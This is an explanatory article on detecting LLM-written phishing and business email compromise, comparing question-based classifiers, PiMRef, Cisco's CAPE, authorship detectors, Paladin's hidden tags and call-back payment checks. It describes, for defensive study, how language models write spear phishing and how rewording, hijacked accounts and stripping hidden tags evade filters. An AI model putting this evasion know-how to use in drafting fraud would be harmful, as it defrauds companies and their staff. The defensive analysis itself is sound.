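The training emails were phishing from 1998 to 2022 and legitimate mail from Enron and SpamAssassin. The test consisted of 333 spear phishing emails, which a company's LLM system had written after researching the targets, and 999 legitimate emails from the same two archives. The detector caught 96% of the spear phishing and wrongly flagged 5% of the legitimate mail, for a precision of 87%. With embeddings from DistilBERT instead of the 21 answers, the same classifier caught 63% of the spear phishing and wrongly flagged 9% of the legitimate mail. With four other embedding models, it caught between 4% and 41% of the spear phishing.

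This is good evidence that the answers carry over to generated text better than embeddings do. People almost certainly wrote all the training mail, so the classifier couldn't have learned to treat LLM writing as a sign of fraud.

The test wasn't entirely new to the detector, however, because Nahmias and colleagues had based some of their questions on features they noticed in emails from the system that produced the test set. The detector might do worse on another generator's emails. The test also included no legitimate mail written by an LLM. This is a concern because, in *SoK*, the gap in persuasion between phishing and legitimate messages nearly vanished when LLMs had written both.

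Liu, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *PiMRef*, reused the emails to test several other detectors. One that has GPT-4 judge each email caught them all, but it also flagged 9.9% of the legitimate emails in a separate set. Neither *PiMRef* nor the benchmark in *SoK* reran the seven-question detector, so its 96% result still rests on the original test.

At a false-positive rate of 5%, the detector would raise about 50,000 false alarms in a million emails. The rate might be lower in an ordinary office, because the team deliberately included marketing emails that resemble phishing.

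The questions would also need to change for BEC. Dana's polished payroll request has no link, flattery or threat, and "Are you at your desk?" would score close to zero on nearly every question. A company could add a question about whether the email asks to change where money goes. That would identify the right emails to check, but not which of them were fraudulent.

### Checking who the sender claims to be

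PiMRef, Liu and colleagues' detector, looks for false claims about the sender's identity instead of suspicious language. It first converts the email into an image and reads the text back from it, which removes invisible characters. A small language model then marks phrases that identify the sender or ask the recipient to do something. PiMRef looks up the claimed organisation in a knowledge base of organisations and their real email domains. If the sender's domain isn't listed for that organisation and the email asks for an action, PiMRef raises an alarm and shows the mismatch.

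If an email claims to come from PayPal but its address ends in an unrelated domain, rewriting the text with an LLM doesn't fix the address. PiMRef's lookup of the claimed sender tolerates misspelled names, so "Payppal" should still match PayPal. For emails that claim to come from a colleague, PiMRef checks that the sender and recipient share a domain. Without this check, recall on an archive of real phishing fell from 91% to 65%.

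To test PiMRef on generated fraud, the team had an LLM write 14,672 spear phishing emails addressed to 681 researchers, using their public profiles. The team did not send any of them. It then had GPT-4o rearrange the greeting, story and request in 500 of these emails while keeping the claimed identity. It also had 500 legitimate emails rewritten in the style of the phishing emails.

| Detector | Generated phishing caught | Rearranged phishing caught | Legitimate mail flagged | Rewritten legitimate mail flagged |
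|---|---|---|---|---|
| PiMRef | 86.4% | 81.0% | 1.2% | 0% |
| HelpHed (text and technical features) | 96.3% | 1.6% | 14.6% | 28.2% |
| ChatSpamDetector (GPT-4) | 76.0% | 47.6% | 9.9% | 0.6% |
| SpamAssassin | 0.1% | 0% | 0.8% | 0% |

HelpHed had the highest recall until the emails were rearranged, and then it caught almost nothing. PiMRef's recall fell by only about five percentage points. It raised no false alarms on 500 rewritten legitimate emails, which is a little odd because its usual rate would have produced about six. The rewriting may have removed some of the identity claims that trigger false alarms.

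The test also favours PiMRef because Liu and colleagues discarded 5,758 emails that impersonated organisations that didn't exist. That made the emails more realistic, but a criminal can invent a plausible consultancy, and PiMRef would have no record to check it against. On another corpus, the team counted only the 2,529 of 8,308 emails that imitated real organisations. In the *SoK* benchmark, PiMRef's MCC was only about 0.08 on both human-written and generated text, possibly because many messages had no sender address to check.

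A small field test was more encouraging. PiMRef ran on the computers of three volunteers, who received 9,369 emails, and caught all 87 simulated attacks the team sent. The university's filter caught three of them. PiMRef's published precision of 90.3% implies about ten false alarms, a very low rate. But most of its correct alarms were for the simulated attacks, and with only the six real phishing emails that the volunteers reported, precision would have been about 38%.

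False alarms mostly come from organisations that send mail through somebody else's domain. The US Internal Revenue Service, for example, sent newsletters through the GovDelivery service. Across 90,155 older legitimate emails, PiMRef flagged 250, and exempting the ten most frequent senders would have removed 216 of these.

The knowledge base is the main practical limit. It began with 3,650 organisations and 4,536 domains, which an LLM agent collected from official websites at about seven minutes per organisation. In a check of 100 organisations, 97% of the domains the agent found were right, and it found 93% of those it should have. But a list of well-known brands won't include most companies' local suppliers. To use it against BEC, a company would have to add its own suppliers' domains, preferably from contracts rather than old emails. PiMRef could then catch a lookalike domain such as the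 one in Eftsure's example.

Liu and colleagues exclude BEC sent from compromised accounts, because the sender's domain is correct. They also exclude messages like "Hi, are you available?", which claim no identity. *PhishSigma++* (2026) takes a related approach, looking for contradictions between the sender, the brand and the link. It compares more elements than PiMRef, but an email with no link and a genuine address contains few contradictions.

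### Who normally writes to whom

A company's mail system also holds information that no single email contains, such as whether a sender has written to the finance department before. *A Modular and Adaptive System for Business Email Compromise Detection* (Brabec, Šrajer and colleagues, 2023) describes CAPE, which Cisco had by then run in a commercial product for more than two years.

CAPE has over 90 small detectors, each of which gives an email a score from 0 to 1 for one behaviour. Some check the text for urgency or a request to act. Others look for an email address disguised as a display name, or for letters from another alphabet. A database called Mail Graph supplies the sender's history, including how often they have written to the recipient and the recipient's company, and over how many days. Logistic regression combines the scores into a verdict, and the system lists the behaviours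 that led to it so that an analyst can check them.

The next table shows why history is harder to disguise than writing style. The weights are invented, and the probability is calculated with the logistic regression formula.

| Signal | Weight | Spoofed sender, urgent wording | Spoofed sender, polished wording | Supplier's real account, taken over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
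| Request to change bank details | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Urgency | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| First email to this company | +2.5 | +2.5 | +2.5 | 0 |
| Known contact's name, new address | +3 | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| Frequent past contact | −4 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Total | | 3 | 2.5 | −7 |
| Probability of fraud | | 95% | 92% | 0.1% |

Polishing the text barely helps the criminal, but taking over the supplier's account makes the same request look almost certainly honest.

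Cisco measured CAPE's precision on real mail by having a team member check 10 to 50 randomly chosen flagged emails each working day. Once the system had stabilised, precision stayed above 80% apart from one brief drop. That is hard to achieve because BEC is so rare, making up only one email in 10,000 to 100,000 by Brabec and colleagues' estimate. At the higher rate, a million emails contain 100 frauds. Even if CAPE caught them all, 80% precision would allow only 25 false alarms, compared with about 50,000 for the seven-question detector.

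The team couldn't measure CAPE's recall, the share of frauds it catches, because that would mean finding the BEC among millions of emails that nobody had flagged. CAPE could have 80% precision and still miss most attacks. The published results also don't separate generated fraud from human-written fraud, so CAPE's resistance to rewording is inferred from its design and hasn't been measured directly.

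Privacy restrictions gave the team access to few ordinary emails, and it expected a model trained on public archives to learn shortcuts. It therefore adjusted many weights by hand and let customer feedback change them only gradually. That makes CAPE hard to reproduce outside a company that handles a lot of email.

### When the account is real

CAPE treats frequent past contact as a strong sign that an email is harmless. Some signs of this kind end the analysis early to save computing time, so the remaining detectors never examine the email. Dube describes another commercial system that analyses the subject and body only if other information, such as the header, looks suspicious. A message from a hijacked supplier account could easily pass that first stage, however alarming its text.

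One response is to learn how each person writes. Dube trains a separate classifier for each sender to judge whether they wrote a new message, and notes that the commercial systems reviewed keep no explicit sender profile. Stringhini and Thonnard built an earlier system on the same principle. According to Nahmias and colleagues, it detected over 90% of spear phishing but needed at least 1,000 past emails from the user. Few suppliers will have sent a customer that many emails.

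LLMs can cause this method to miss fraudulent emails and flag genuine ones. A criminal who has hijacked a mailbox has plenty of the owner's emails for a model to imitate, and the owner's style may change suddenly when they start using a chatbot.

Account activity can provide evidence that doesn't depend on how an email is written. *LEGION* (2026), a benchmark for LLM agents that investigate security alerts, includes checks for new inbox rules, changes to multifactor authentication and repeated sign-in prompts. An inbox rule that hides replies from the payroll office would be a strong warning. These checks could help with payroll diversion from an employee's hijacked mailbox, but a company can inspect only its own accounts, so a customer can't see a supplier's sign-in records.

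### Proofpoint's claim about behavioural signals

Proofpoint, an email security company, goes further and argues that generative AI is weakening behavioural signals in general. In its main example, reported in The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026), a single criminal contacted more than 30 estate agents at one company, using a different account, property and wording each time. Every conversation ended with an invitation to a video meeting. The accounts were real mailboxes that had never contacted the agents before, so a filter had no history to compare, and the varied wording left no repeated text to match.

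The example shows a real weakness, but mainly in businesses that expect to hear from strangers. An estate agent can't treat a first enquiry as suspicious, and couldn't before LLMs existed. An accounts department can be suspicious when a stranger asks to change an existing supplier's bank details, because a stranger has little reason to do so. LLMs make it easier to vary messages, which defeats filters that look for copies of known ones.

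Some behavioural clues also remained in this campaign. One enquiry arrived at 2:58 a.m. and the meeting invitation followed 13 minutes later, although odd timing is one of the signals that AI is supposed to be removing. Invented email histories can also be unconvincing, like the badly formatted forwarded messages in the August 2026 campaign.

Proofpoint recommends analysing what the sender of a message is trying to achieve, and it sells products that do this. The Hacker News gives no detection rates from before and after criminals adopted LLMs, so the claim that these signals are becoming less reliable is a vendor's opinion supported by examples. Analysing intent could at least connect the differently worded conversations with the estate agents, because they all led to the same request.

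### LLM authorship as a warning sign

If criminals use LLMs, a filter might treat machine-written text as suspicious in itself. In *David versus Goliath* (2024), Greco, Desolda and colleagues trained eight models to distinguish 1,000 human-written phishing emails from 1,000 generated ones, using 30 measures of style. Accuracy ranged from 94.1% to 99.8%. They favoured logistic regression, which was 99.0% accurate, because people can see which feature affected its decision most.

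These scores are misleadingly high. All the generated emails came from one chatbot and one prompt template, while the human-written ones came from the Nazario and Nigerian archives, so the two groups differed in subject and age as well as authorship. The team also left paraphrased emails for later work, and cites evidence that even light paraphrasing can make authorship detectors much less accurate.

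More recent results are much weaker. In the *SoK* benchmark, T5-Phishing, an authorship detector, had an MCC of 0.41 on messages from GPT-5.4 but −0.15 on messages from Ministral.

Greco and colleagues intended their detector to check emails that another system had already flagged, so that the warning could explain that an AI might have written them. They didn't test whether this explanation helps people. It could backfire if readers conclude that a suspicious email is safer when its warning doesn't mention AI.

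How much authorship reveals about fraud depends on how many honest people use LLMs too. Let $a$ be the share of fraud that LLMs write and $b$ the share of legitimate mail. For a perfect authorship detector, a flag changes the odds of fraud as follows:

$$\text{odds after the flag} = \text{odds before the flag} \times \frac{a}{b}$$

In a hypothetical example, one email in 10,000 is fraudulent, and LLMs write 90% of fraudulent emails but only 10% of legitimate ones. An email flagged as LLM-written is then about nine times as likely to be fraudulent as the average email, but more than 99.9% of flagged emails are still legitimate. If LLMs also write 90% of legitimate emails, the flag doesn't help distinguish them from fraud.

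### Hidden tags from the model's provider

*Paladin* (Pang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of this problem by marking only text related to phishing. The method trains a model to insert a hidden tag whenever the model writes about certain sensitive subjects. A company would add this training before releasing a model for anyone to download. A scanner can then look for the tags, and an honest payment reminder shouldn't contain one.

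The tags have to survive deliberate attempts to remove them, because anyone who downloads a model can train it further. Pang and colleagues tested versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, including after such training. They report detection accuracy above 90%, though they also give 85% for the subtler tags. Scanning took about 1% as long as comparable methods.

The main obstacle is that the model's provider has to cooperate. A criminal can use a model downloaded before the tags existed, or have an untagged model reword the tagged text. The tags also need to stay secret, because criminals who learn them can strip them out, but email companies have to know the tags to detect them.

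BEC makes it hard to choose what should trigger a tag. The model can fairly easily recognise a request to write a fake bank alert, but a request to tell payroll about a new account looks innocent. If the model tagged both, it would also tag emails from employees who had really changed banks.

A provider could instead keep a searchable record of everything its model writes. Greco and colleagues cite a test by Krishna and others in which a search of 15 million stored texts detected 80–97% of paraphrased texts and wrongly matched 1% of human-written ones. This method handles paraphrasing better than most authorship detectors, but it matches honest users' text as readily as criminals' and doesn't cover models that criminals run on their own computers.

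### Confirming the payment outside email

An email filter has to judge every message, but a company can limit its own checks to requests that involve payments. When an email that appears to come from a supplier asks to change the supplier's bank details, a clerk calls the supplier to confirm the request. The clerk uses the telephone number in the company's records, because a fraudster would put their own number in the email. The company keeps the old bank details until the supplier confirms the change.

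The clerk's call to the supplier works against a hijacked email account because the criminal usually doesn't control the supplier's telephone. It works whether a person or an LLM wrote the request, and however well it is written. A cloned voice wouldn't be enough to defeat this check, because the clerk places the call. The criminal would need to intercept it or have someone at the supplier's end confirm the false request.

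This rule flags every change of bank details, so its false-positive rate on those requests is 100%. That would be impractical for a million emails but is manageable for a few dozen requests. If a company receives 20 a month and each call takes ten minutes, the calls cost about $1,600 a year at $40 an hour. Preventing one loss of $123,000, the average in BEC complaints to the FBI, would cover about 77 years of calls.

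The rule has gaps. A fraudster might first send a harmless-looking notice of a new telephone number and wait for somebody to update the records, so changes to contact details need the same check. A clerk may skip the call when the chief executive appears to be in a hurry. A call about changed details also won't stop an invoice from a supplier the company has never used, such as the fake ServiceNow bill. To catch one, the clerk has to find a matching purchase order or call the executive who supposedly approved the payment.

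A second approver helps only if that person checks the request independently, because two managers who read the same forged email thread can make the same mistake. Payment verification also doesn't protect data, so a request for the list of customers who owe money needs its own confirmation before anyone sends the file.

The argument for requiring staff to call back rests mainly on how the fraud works, not on a measured reduction in losses. The FBI's loss totals don't separate victims who had such a rule from those who didn't, and a company that stops a fraud with a telephone call has no loss to report. A company could measure the effect by sending its payroll clerks simulated requests and requiring half of the clerks to call before changing an account.
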